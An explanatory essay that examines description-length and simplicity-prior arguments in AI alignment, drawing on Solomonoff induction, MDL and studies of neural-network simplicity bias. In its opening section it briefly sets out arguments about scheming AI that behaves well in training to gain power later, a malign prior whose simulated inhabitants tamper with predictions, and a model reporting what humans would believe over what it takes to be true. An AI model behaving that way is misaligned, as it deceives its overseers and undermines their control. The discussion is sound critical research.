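# Description length as an argument in AI alignment: where it clarifies and where it misleads

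## What description length measures and how it becomes a probability

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated language. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of coding and communication. Statisticians and philosophers use it to make Occam's razor precise. When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, they prefer the one with the shorter description. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, use description length to argue that a training process, or an idealised reasoner, will settle on one hypothesis, goal or program because its rivals take more bits to specify.

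*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. The next house is 4 if the numbers count upwards, or 5 if they are 1 followed by the primes. Both rules fit everything he has seen. Almost everyone expects 4, and a natural explanation is that "count upwards" is the shorter rule.

Four well-known arguments in alignment have this form. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops Paul Christiano's worry about an idealised predictor that weights programs by their length: some of the shortest programs that fit our data may simulate universes whose inhabitants tamper with the output. The second argument concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for goals the developers did not intend. So many goals would motivate scheming that the simplest of them may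 well be simpler than the goal the developers wanted. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this argument at length, and Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) rejects the version that rests on counting. The third argument is that human values take so many bits to state that a process which favours short goals will miss them. The fourth is that an AI trained to answer questions will learn to say what a human observer would believe, because that rule may be shorter than the rule of reporting what the AI itself represents as true.

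All four depend on a step from bits to odds, and that step has an exact form.

### Programs and their lengths

A program, for this purpose, is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine can imitate every other machine if the right string comes first; any general-purpose programming language will do, given unlimited memory. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes the usual version. It has a one-way input tape that holds the program and a one-way output tape on which the machine writes and never goes back to correct. Pick one universal machine U as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length of the shortest program that makes U print it:

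K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a thousand 9s has a low K because a short loop prints it. A thousand digits drawn at random almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on its K, but no procedure finds the shortest program for every string, so in practice people argue from upper bounds and estimates. K also depends on the choice of U. Switching between two machines changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string, but that constant can be large.

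The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input, so it measures how much remains to be described once y is known. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a picture that takes about a million bits to describe, repeated forever. The whole sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but given one copy of the picture, describing the rest takes only a handful of bits, enough for an instruction to repeat it. Several alignment arguments rely on the same contrast, because a goal with a long description on its own may have a short one for a system that already has the relevant concepts.

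For lengths to become probabilities, the programs must form a prefix-free code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with a code in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11. A reader can split any message in this code into letters without separators. If c were 01 instead, the string 010 could mean "ab" or "ca".

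Prefix-free codes limit the number of short descriptions. Of all infinite strings of bits, a fraction 2^−k begin with any given k-bit codeword. No string can begin with two different codewords, because no codeword in a prefix-free code is the beginning of another. The fractions for all the codewords therefore add up to at most 1, which is known as Kraft's inequality. Each codeword of k bits or fewer accounts for at least 2^−k of the strings, so there can be at most 2^k such codewords. For example, at most 1,024 things can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that at most 2^k predictors can have a description length of k or less.

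A short description therefore sets a string apart, provided the code was chosen before the data were seen. Grünwald shows that at most one in 2^k bit strings of a given length can be compressed by more than k bits, so fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. He adds that once the data are in, anyone can design a code in which the observed string is written as "1". Someone who has already picked out a goal or a hypothesis can likewise design a code that gives it a short description.

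### From coin flips to odds

Now let a fair coin write the input tape. The chance that the tape begins with one particular program of L bits is (1/2)^L. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the universal prior in just this way: the probability of x is the chance that the machine's output starts with x when its input is a run of fair coin flips. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. Summing over the programs that do the job gives

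M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where p ranges over the programs whose output begins with x and which would no longer produce x if they lost their last bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter use a count to show that this set-up favours simplicity without explicitly assuming it. If all bit strings of some large length ℓ are equally likely, a program of L bits begins 2^(ℓ−L) of them, and the bits after the program are padding. Short programs get more weight because more strings begin with them. The preference for simplicity therefore comes from treating all the strings as equally likely, though it also depends on the machine chosen at the start.

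If one program has L bits and another has L + d, their weights are 2^−L and 2^−(L+d), so the odds are 2^d to 1 in favour of the shorter one. Bayes's rule multiplies these prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses gave the data, so the odds don't change if both fit the data perfectly. One extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, ten bits divide it by about a thousand, and twenty divide it by about a million. Suppose that on some machine the counting rule takes 20 bits and the prime rule takes 35. The man on the street should then favour house number 4 over 5 by 2^15, or 32,768, to 1.

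Those odds compare two programs, but many programs can compute the same rule. If 2^m different programs of L + m bits compute the same rule, their combined weight equals that of a single program of L bits. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that the shortest program dominates the sum, so 2^−K(x) can stand in for M(x). Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the two do not quite match, even up to a constant factor.

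The factor of two per bit also depends on how the prior is written down. Any probability distribution over infinitely many programs must eventually decline, since at most 1/ε of them can each have a probability of ε or more. But a distribution can still favor 500-bit programs over 50-bit ones, as long as the decline begins at some point. The steady halving comes from using a fair coin to generate the input, and Sterkenburg points out that many other random sources on the input tape generate exactly the same family of universal priors when the choice of machine is left open.

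The case for using the universal prior M as a predictor rests on a bound Solomonoff proved on its errors. Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution μ. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability M gives to the next bit and the true probability. The expected sum of these errors over an endless sequence is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the bound is about 693 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs, so all but a vanishing share of the predictions must be nearly right. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999) calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur, and much of the dispute over malign priors is about their timing.

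Running time plays no part in any of this. A 100-bit program that needs longer than the age of the universe weighs exactly as much as a 100-bit program that finishes at once. A speed penalty is a prior, or a cost in training, that counts time as well as length. Rathmanner and Hutter give the version due to Leonid Levin:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's score. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, about a trillion, scores 140. A 130-bit program that finishes in 32 steps scores 135 and is therefore preferred, though on length alone the shorter program would be about a billion times more probable. Unlike K, this score is computable, because the time penalty eventually rules out any program that keeps running without producing an answer. The penalty can reverse the conclusion of an argument that favours a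 short but slow hypothesis.

### Trading length against fit

Real data are noisy, and the rule that fits them best is usually a bad one. The minimum description length rule, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, puts length and fit on one scale. Choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number that describe the data once the hypothesis is known. A hypothesis that fits well leaves only small errors to record.

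Suppose we want to encode a list of measurements, each a whole number from 0 to 1,023, made at known times. A lookup table stores each measurement in 10 bits. A straight line needs two coefficients, say 10 bits each, plus a correction for every point. If the line always comes within a few units, so that eight possible corrections suffice, each correction takes 3 bits. A cubic curve needs four coefficients, or 40 bits, but suppose it fits a little better and its corrections take 2 bits each.

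| Measurements | Lookup table | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 bits | 26 bits | 44 bits |
| 10 | 100 bits | 50 bits | 60 bits |
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 320 bits | 240 bits |

With two points there is nothing to learn, and the table gives the shortest total description. With ten points, the line does. With a hundred, the cubic does, because it saves more bits on the data than the extra 20 its coefficients require. MDL minimizes the combined length of the hypothesis and the data encoded with it, not the length of the hypothesis alone, and the chosen hypothesis tends to grow longer as data come in.

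Because a code length is the negative logarithm of a probability, minimising this sum is mathematically equivalent to choosing the most probable hypothesis by Bayes's rule with a prior of 2^−L(H). Grünwald nevertheless treats MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, and denies that it rests on a belief that short hypotheses are likelier to be true. His example is a set of noisy measurements of an exponential curve. Every polynomial is a false hypothesis about that curve, but MDL chooses polynomials of higher degree as the sample grows, and with high probability they get closer and closer to the curve. MDL's record in statistics therefore shows that preferring short rules is a good way to learn, but a claim about which rule a given process will in fact produce needs separate support.

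Grünwald also concedes that L(H) is the weak part of the two-part rule, since the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. The lookup table would take almost no bits to describe in a language that had those hundred measurements built in as a single symbol. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys less arbitrary versions that statisticians have worked out for many families of models, but alignment arguments nearly always use the crude version.

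Yang and colleagues state a guarantee for data without noise. Suppose a rule of k bits produces the right answers, and a learner picks the shortest rule that agrees with n independent examples. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new cases from the same source is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 0.7 per cent. The guarantee does not cover cases from a different source. Two rules can agree on every training example and have similar guarantees but disagree about everything else, as the two house-numbering rules do from the fourth house on. That disagreement is usually what matters in alignment, where a model has behaved well in training and people want to know which of the rules that fit its training it will follow afterwards.

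### When "simple" only means "likely"

If we define the length of a hypothesis as the negative logarithm of its probability, then "simpler hypotheses are likelier" is true by definition, whatever the probabilities are. By Kraft's inequality, a code with those lengths exists (up to rounding), and under that code likelier hypotheses are shorter. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half and so a length of about one bit, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several bits. Because these lengths only restate the probabilities, they can't also be a reason for them.

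Carlsmith reads Occam's razor as a substantive claim, one that can be false: if we define simplicity independently of probability, simpler hypotheses will turn out to be more likely. It is easy to confuse this with using "simple" to mean "probable". *Scheming AIs* mentions a box of gas, in which "evenly spread out" counts as simpler than "all in one corner" if simplicity means how little work it takes to bring the arrangement about. But the two descriptions are about equally short, so anyone who calls the even spread simpler is probably relying on the fact that it is more common.

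Sterkenburg makes the same point against the universal prior. Every predictor corresponds to some description-length function, so every predictor has a "simplicity bias" of some kind, and observing that a learning method has one tells us very little. He argues that Solomonoff's theorem holds because the prior gives some weight to every candidate in its class, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. This seems right about the theorem itself. The coin-flip derivation shows what follows if coin flips generate the programs. Whether evolution, a physical universe or the training of a neural network behaves at all like that is a separate factual question for each.

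### Four questions for any such argument

An argument that moves from bits to odds has to answer the following.

1. In what language? A gap of 15 bits settles nothing if an equally reasonable reference machine would shift it by 50.

2. Describing what object? The candidates include a function (the bare relation of inputs to outputs), a program that computes it, the weights of a network that implements it, and a goal given a world model, meaning the part of a system that represents how things are. Carlsmith separates the length of a network's algorithm once somebody has rewritten it in a language like Python from the number of parameters the network spends on it. A goal given a world model may need only a pointer, a short specification that picks out a concept already there, however long the concept would be to spell out from nothing.

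3. At what odds per bit? Under the universal prior the answer is two to one. Developers do not produce neural networks by flipping coins onto a program tape, so for them the rate, and whether there is a steady rate at all, is something to measure.

4. Against which rivals that fit equally well? Rathmanner and Hutter send a second man down the street, one who has already seen that the house after 3 is number 5. Plain counting is now refuted and the prime rule fits. But "count upwards, with number 4 missing" fits too. If the exception costs 8 bits on top of the 20 for counting, it comes to 28 against 35 for the primes, and the odds are still 128 to 1 against the prime rule.

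## How far the choice of programming language changes the answer

In the house-number example, counting took 20 bits and the primes took 35 on an unspecified machine. Another machine would give other lengths, and the definition of K does not specify which machine to use. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s.

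### The invariance theorem

Take two programming languages, U and V, and write in U a translator for V: a program that reads any V program and does whatever V would have done with it. If the translator is c bits long, every V program of L bits becomes a U program of L + c bits. So for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

A d-bit translator in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d. Both constants depend on the two languages but not on x. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove the theorem with a machine that imitates machine number e when its input starts with e zeros and a 1, so the imitation adds e + 1 bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where a single constant bounds the difference for every string. The notes add that the theorem does not apply to some universal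 machines. A machine that takes program number q as a row of q 1s can imitate every other machine, but a 30-bit program may need a billion symbols, and no constant bounds the increase.

Most alignment arguments compare two hypotheses, so they depend on the difference between the hypotheses' lengths. Changing the language can lengthen one hypothesis by up to d bits and shorten the other by up to c. The difference can therefore change by up to c + d bits, and the odds by a factor of up to 2^(c+d).

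### A one-symbol command for the primes

Let U be the language in which counting takes 20 bits and the primes 35. In a second language, V, a program whose first bit is 1 prints 1 and then the primes, and a program whose first bit is 0 runs the rest as a U program. V is as universal as U, because any U program runs in V with a 0 added at the front. But in V the primes take 1 bit and counting takes 21. The odds for the next house were 32,768 to 1 in favour of number 4 under U, and are about a million to 1 in favour of number 5 under V.

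In this case, a single house numbered 4 is enough to correct the effect of the language choice, because it eliminates the prime rule in both languages. Evidence usually accumulates more slowly. Suppose the two hypotheses are a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four, and the language gives the fair coin an undeserved head start of 20 bits. If the coin is in fact biased, each toss supplies about 0.19 bits of evidence on average, so it takes about 106 tosses to cancel the head start. A head start of 300 bits takes about 1,600 tosses.

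A language can also favour a hypothesis that the available data cannot distinguish from its rival. Suppose the command "1" prints the numbers from 1 to 50 and then switches to primes. Houses 4 to 50 fit this rule as well as they fit plain counting, so the odds are still a million to one after 47 more observations. Neth's example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* is a string of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but on what he calls a "gruesome" machine it is longer. The name refers to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not, so every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue.

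*LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, points out that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Switching between two universal machines changes a sequence's complexity by at most a constant. That constant is negligible for very long sequences, but the paper treats it as a fundamental problem for short ones.

### Where the constant washes out

The theorem is most reassuring for a predictor that makes many predictions and receives the right answer after each one. Rathmanner and Hutter give a more general form of Solomonoff's bound on total error, ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The language affects the bound only through w. Switching to a language with a 300-bit translator adds at most 300 ln 2, or about 208, to the bound, which is small when spread over a million predictions.

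A bound of 208 on total error still allows any single decision to be wrong. Similarly, if the shortest program for a fixed sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee that any of the first m predictions will be correct (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

It also matters whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. Sterkenburg notes that if we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, its two complexities can differ by any amount. Someone who argues that one goal is simpler than another has usually fixed the goals without naming a machine, so the second case applies.

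### An agent that never finds out

The constant does the most harm when an agent's own choices determine what it observes. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, holds a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Leike and Hutter show why by building two priors, each universal in the technical sense.

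The indifference prior is for an agent that counts only the rewards from its first m steps. Suppose each action is a single bit. On the modified machine, every program starts with m extra bits, and the machine flips the agent's action at each step where the corresponding extra bit is 1. Since the prior gives every pattern of extra bits equal weight, the environment receives random bits whatever the agent does. The agent's actions therefore make no difference to the rewards it expects, so every policy is optimal and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

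The dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, for example "do nothing". It assigns a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell. The prior assigns a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number, to an ordinary universal mixture of environments. While the agent does nothing, both components predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays about 99 per cent sure that doing anything else leads to hell. It therefore values any other action at less than 0.01, on a scale where the maximum is 1, and keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

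The policy can be bad. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. With a row of slot machines, such a prior can keep AIXI playing any one machine forever, as long as that machine pays something. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may not learn about those it avoids.

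Adding deliberate exploration helps. Leike and Hutter cite Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine is chosen. But BayesExp must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, so the remedy is suitable only where such mistakes are acceptable.

The indifference prior can be dismissed as the product of an absurd machine, because ordinary programs need m extra bits to run on that machine, which is a million bits for an agent that looks a million steps ahead. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. By Leike and Hutter's formula, ordinary programs need about 7 extra bits to run on its machine when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and this description need not be long when the policy is "do nothing". A rule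 that admits every machine with reasonably short translators could therefore admit the dogmatic prior's machine.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer the worry about language by arguing that predictions made with different languages converge. By the invariance theorem, each universal prior gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it, so anything with positive probability under one has positive probability under all. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, their predictions merge as data accumulate. A separate worry is that no program can compute a universal prior. Defenders reply that it can be approximated by searching for short programs up to some time limit and using the best ones found.

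Neth argues that they cannot have both answers, using a 1963 construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, Putnam constructs a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives a lower probability. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor. Yet the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. For a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, Neth's version of the construction yields all zeros. After a billion zeros, that predictor still gives the next zero a probability of one half, while another computable predictor may have predicted only zeros from the start.

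Two approximations can have different blind spots of this kind, in which case the convergence theorem does not apply to them. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of two such approximations must assign positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence. One could admit only approximations with the same blind spots, but that means assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur. A referee suggested to Neth that the approximations are only tools for reporting one's real, uncomputable probabilities. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear whether anyone could have an uncomputable one.

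The dilemma removes the guarantee that approximations will agree, but it does not show that sensible ones will diverge. If two approximations each give some weight to the program producing the data, both will learn to predict the data. But an actual AI system does not use a universal prior, so nobody can defend a claim about it by saying that all universal priors eventually agree.

### Sterkenburg's case against the razor

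Even an uncomputable ideal might justify a preference for simplicity, but Sterkenburg attributes the method's success to its giving every candidate some weight, not to Occam's razor. A bound on losses supports this. A predictor's loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On every sequence, a weighted mixture of candidates loses at most −log₂ w more bits than a candidate of weight w. The proof requires only that the weights are positive and add up to at most 1, so the theorem still holds if a 10-bit program and a 500-bit program swap weights. Favouring short programs gives a tighter bound when the true program is short, but the theorem doesn't show that true programs tend to be short, which is the assumption Occam's razor was supposed to justify.

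Sterkenburg also doubts that the universal prior can serve as an ideal for real methods to approximate. He points out that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of cut-offs that make the method count as an approximation. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method until someone picks a machine. The reasons for picking it are then reasons for a particular inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well.

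*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses the coin-flip derivation to defend Occam's razor by assuming that a universal machine running a uniformly random program generates our world. Even if that is true, we still have to choose which universal machine to use.

Sterkenburg's criticism has less force against arguments that only describe what a reasoner with a universal prior would believe, such as the malign-prior argument. That argument still requires a choice of universal machine, but it doesn't depend on Occam's razor being true.

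### Do natural languages agree?

The usual reply is that nobody uses machines contrived to make complex strings look simple. Rathmanner and Hutter call the machine that gives a complex string a length of 1 a "philosophical nuisance". If a language's variable j already holds some long string, "print j" is a short program, but compiling it to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, produces code that includes the whole string. They propose to count a machine as natural if it has a short translator on some agreed reference machine, and they assume that natural machines all have short translators for one another.

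No agreed reference machine exists, and choosing the most natural one for the purpose would be circular. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more probable, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

Another reply is that every method of inference needs some starting point, so this one is no worse than the others. Neth agrees that his argument should not trouble subjective Bayesians, who think a prior expresses someone's assumptions. But on that view, a person who says "this hypothesis is simpler" is stating one of their own assumptions, and a listener with different assumptions has no reason to accept it.

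### Comparing the gap with the translators

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that Kolmogorov expected complexity values from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be practically unique. His figure is an educated guess, but it makes the theorem useful in practice. Changing the language won't reverse a description-length comparison if the gap in bits exceeds the combined length of any plausible pair of programs that translate between the two languages, one in each direction.

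If 300 bits is a fair allowance in each direction, the threshold is 600 bits. A gap of 10,000 bits passes easily, because no admissible language can reduce it below 9,400. A gap of 15 or 100 bits does not pass. An argument that rests on such a small gap may still be correct, since the theorem describes the worst case and ordinary languages may well rank the two hypotheses the same way. But its author then has to show this by writing out both hypotheses in several languages, chosen before anyone knew which hypothesis would be shorter in each.

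Background knowledge y lowers the threshold if it already contains translators between the two languages, because a translator then adds only the few bits needed to locate it in y to the conditional complexity K(x|y). The gap between the two hypotheses' description lengths tends to shrink too, because y may also contain most of what made one longer than the other. The test therefore requires calculating the threshold and the gap for the same y.

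## Whether trained neural networks favour short descriptions

Under the universal prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, because fair coin flips determine its bits. Developers instead train neural networks by gradient descent. They start with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, and adjust them in small steps that reduce the error on training examples. Whether gradient descent favours short descriptions, and how strongly per bit, depends partly on how often random weights produce each possible behaviour.

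### From weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights computes one function from inputs to outputs, and the parameter-function map takes the setting to that function. Many settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f.

Weights that make no difference are like padding on a program tape, because they can take any value. Suppose a function works as long as 10 particular weights fall in the right range, and each has a one in ten chance of doing so. Random weights will then produce that function ten billion times as often as one that needs 20 weights in range at the same odds.

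Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves a version of this effect for networks of logic gates. In the smallest case, two gates read the same two true-or-false inputs, and a top gate reads their outputs. Each gate can be any of the 16 possible rules for turning two such values into one. That makes 4,096 ways to choose the three gates, but the whole network can compute only 16 functions. Of these choices, 17 per cent compute "always true", 5 per cent "true if either input is true" and 4 per cent "copy one input". An even split would give each function about 6 per cent.

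The reason is that a randomly chosen top gate is often lopsided. If it outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs, each row of the network's truth table has a 3/4 chance of being true. All four rows are then true 32 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if each row were a fair coin flip. Adding more layers compounds the effect.

Fink measures a function's information content as the number of bits needed to specify how many 1s its truth table contains, and then which of the tables with that many 1s it is. With three inputs, "always false" takes 3.2 bits and "all three are true" takes 6.2. As layers are added, the probabilities of all functions except "always true" and "always false" approach a pattern in which each extra bit halves the probability. This matches the universal prior, although no one built the pattern in by hand.

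With k inputs, however, the two constant functions, "always true" and "always false", come to dominate at a depth of around 2^k layers. For six inputs, Fink's earlier draft, *Why AI works* (2026), gives each a probability of 0.1 per cent at 9 layers, 5.6 per cent at 27, 30 per cent at 81 and 48 per cent at 243. Fink's *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026) derives the distribution at every finite depth and confirms that the bias peaks at a depth proportional to 2^k and then collapses.

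A larger problem with reading this as a preference for short programs is that a function's probability in Fink's machine depends only on the number of 1s in its truth table. With eight inputs, "copy the first input" outputs 1 in 128 of the 256 rows, so its information content is about 260 bits, although a program for it is tiny. It is as probable as any one of the nearly 6 × 10^75 other tables with the same number of 1s, almost all of which look like noise. Fink proves a bias towards functions whose tables are mostly 0s or mostly 1s. Some of these have short programs, but so do many functions with more balanced tables.

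### Real networks on 128 inputs

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias in actual neural networks. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and computed Boolean functions of seven inputs. Seven Boolean inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew random weights a hundred million times and recorded which function each draw produced.

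Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they used a stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the idea behind common file compressors, which gives a string a low score if it keeps repeating earlier patterns. The probability of a function fell exponentially with this score. The general form of the bound is

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is the measured complexity and a and b are constants. It is an upper bound, so a function can be simple and still rare.

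This finding has more content than what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. The volume hypothesis is that solutions which generalise well occupy a large volume of weight space, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats it as a consequence of simplicity bias. That would be circular if "simple" merely meant "large in volume", but the Lempel-Ziv score is computed from the output string alone. However, a string of nearly all 0s also compresses well, so some of the trend may be due to Fink's lopsidedness.

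Mingard and colleagues varied the simplicity bias to test whether it explains good performance. They did this by changing the spread of the random starting weights in networks whose units have an S-shaped response (the tanh function). A small spread puts the network in an ordered regime, where similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, while a large spread makes it chaotic, so that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplicity bias is strong at a spread of 1 and weaker at 8.

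Even the weaker bias at a spread of 8 makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity, so each function's probability has to halve with each bit for simple and complex functions to be equally common overall. If it fell by a factor of 1.74 per bit instead, any single 20-bit function would still be far more probable than any single 100-bit one, but 100-bit functions as a group would be about 65,000 times as probable as 20-bit functions. At a spread of 1 the two effects nearly cancel and random weights give simple and complex functions about equally often, while at a spread of 8 they give mostly complex functions.

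The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test half. The strongly biased network made far fewer test errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

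Gradient descent might have had its own preferences, unrelated to those of random weights. Mingard and colleagues tested this with Bayes's rule. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets m random training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. For an error rate of 10 per cent and 64 examples, that is about one in 850. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior gives a prediction of how complex the learned functions will be:

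P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with complexity K, and ε(K) is calculated from the five functions at that complexity with the lowest errors. The prediction captured the main trends in what gradient descent found across simple and complex targets, different amounts of training data, and both the strongly and weakly biased networks. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. In this setting, gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing random weights until a draw fits the data.

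The researchers also trained networks on two small image sets, one of 1,000 handwritten digits and one of 5,000 photographs. Networks with larger starting weights again made more errors on new images. But these systems were too big for the researchers to calculate the likelihoods, so the results resemble the Boolean case but don't test the formula.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the count of weight settings with a volume. For a solution with low loss (the average error in training), this is the volume of the surrounding weight space where the loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

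In a model with two weights that both matter, the low-loss region is a small ellipse and λ is 1. If one weight can vary freely, the region is a long valley and λ is 1/2. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 divides the ellipse's volume by 100 but the valley's by only 10. For a regular model, in which every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks have many redundant directions, so their λ is lower than that.

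Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give Watanabe's formula for the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole model, averaged over its prior, assigns to n training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example at the best weights. The same expression applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, and Bayes's rule gives each neighbourhood a probability proportional to e^(−F). If two solutions have equal loss and their coefficients differ by 1, the odds in favour of the lower coefficient are therefore n to 1. With a million examples that is a million to one, or about 20 bits. A difference of 1/2 gives a thousand to one.

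So the odds here depend on the amount of data, unlike those of the universal prior. A difference of 1 in the learning coefficient changes the odds by about 10 bits after a thousand examples and 20 after a million.

The assumption of equal loss matters a great deal. With a million examples, raising λ by 1 adds about 13.8 to λ log n, so the solution with the higher λ is still preferred if its loss is lower by more than 0.000014 per example. With more data, an even smaller difference is enough. As in the example of the straight line and the cubic curve, the preferred solution becomes more complex as data accumulate, unless a simpler one fits exactly as well. Anyone arguing that training will produce one goal rather than another because it is simpler therefore has to show that the two goals lead to almost identical scores in training.

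*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the coefficient λ to description length by constructing a two-part code in which solutions that occupy more volume have shorter codewords. When the data come from a distribution the model can represent, the code needs about λ log n more than the shortest possible average message. The network's architecture is the language of this code, so a different architecture would give a different code.

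They also tested whether the coefficient tracks how far a real network can be compressed, using Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values remaining with an estimate of the coefficient. The relationship was nearly linear over a large range of training checkpoints (R² = 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints. The estimates are sensitive to their settings, and nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

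This is good evidence that the coefficient measures something like the information stored in the weights, but it doesn't show that training picks the solution with the lowest coefficient among equally good ones. In the Pythia models, the estimated coefficient rose during training, as one would expect if the networks reached lower loss by becoming more complex.

### Translating between programs and networks

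An alignment argument about short programs must show how program length relates to the probability that training produces a given network. The invariance theorem relates program lengths in two programming languages, because each language can simulate the other with an interpreter of fixed length. For programs and neural networks, researchers have established only one of the two directions in any generality.

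Troiani and Murfet prove that the universal prior's code length for n examples is at most the free energy plus a constant. The universal prior includes a program that draws random weights for a network and then generates data from it. The constant is the length of this program, which covers the description of the architecture, and the free energy comes from the network's loss and learning coefficient. A universal predictor therefore does nearly as well as Bayesian learning on the network. But the bound would also hold for a network that was very bad at learning short programs.

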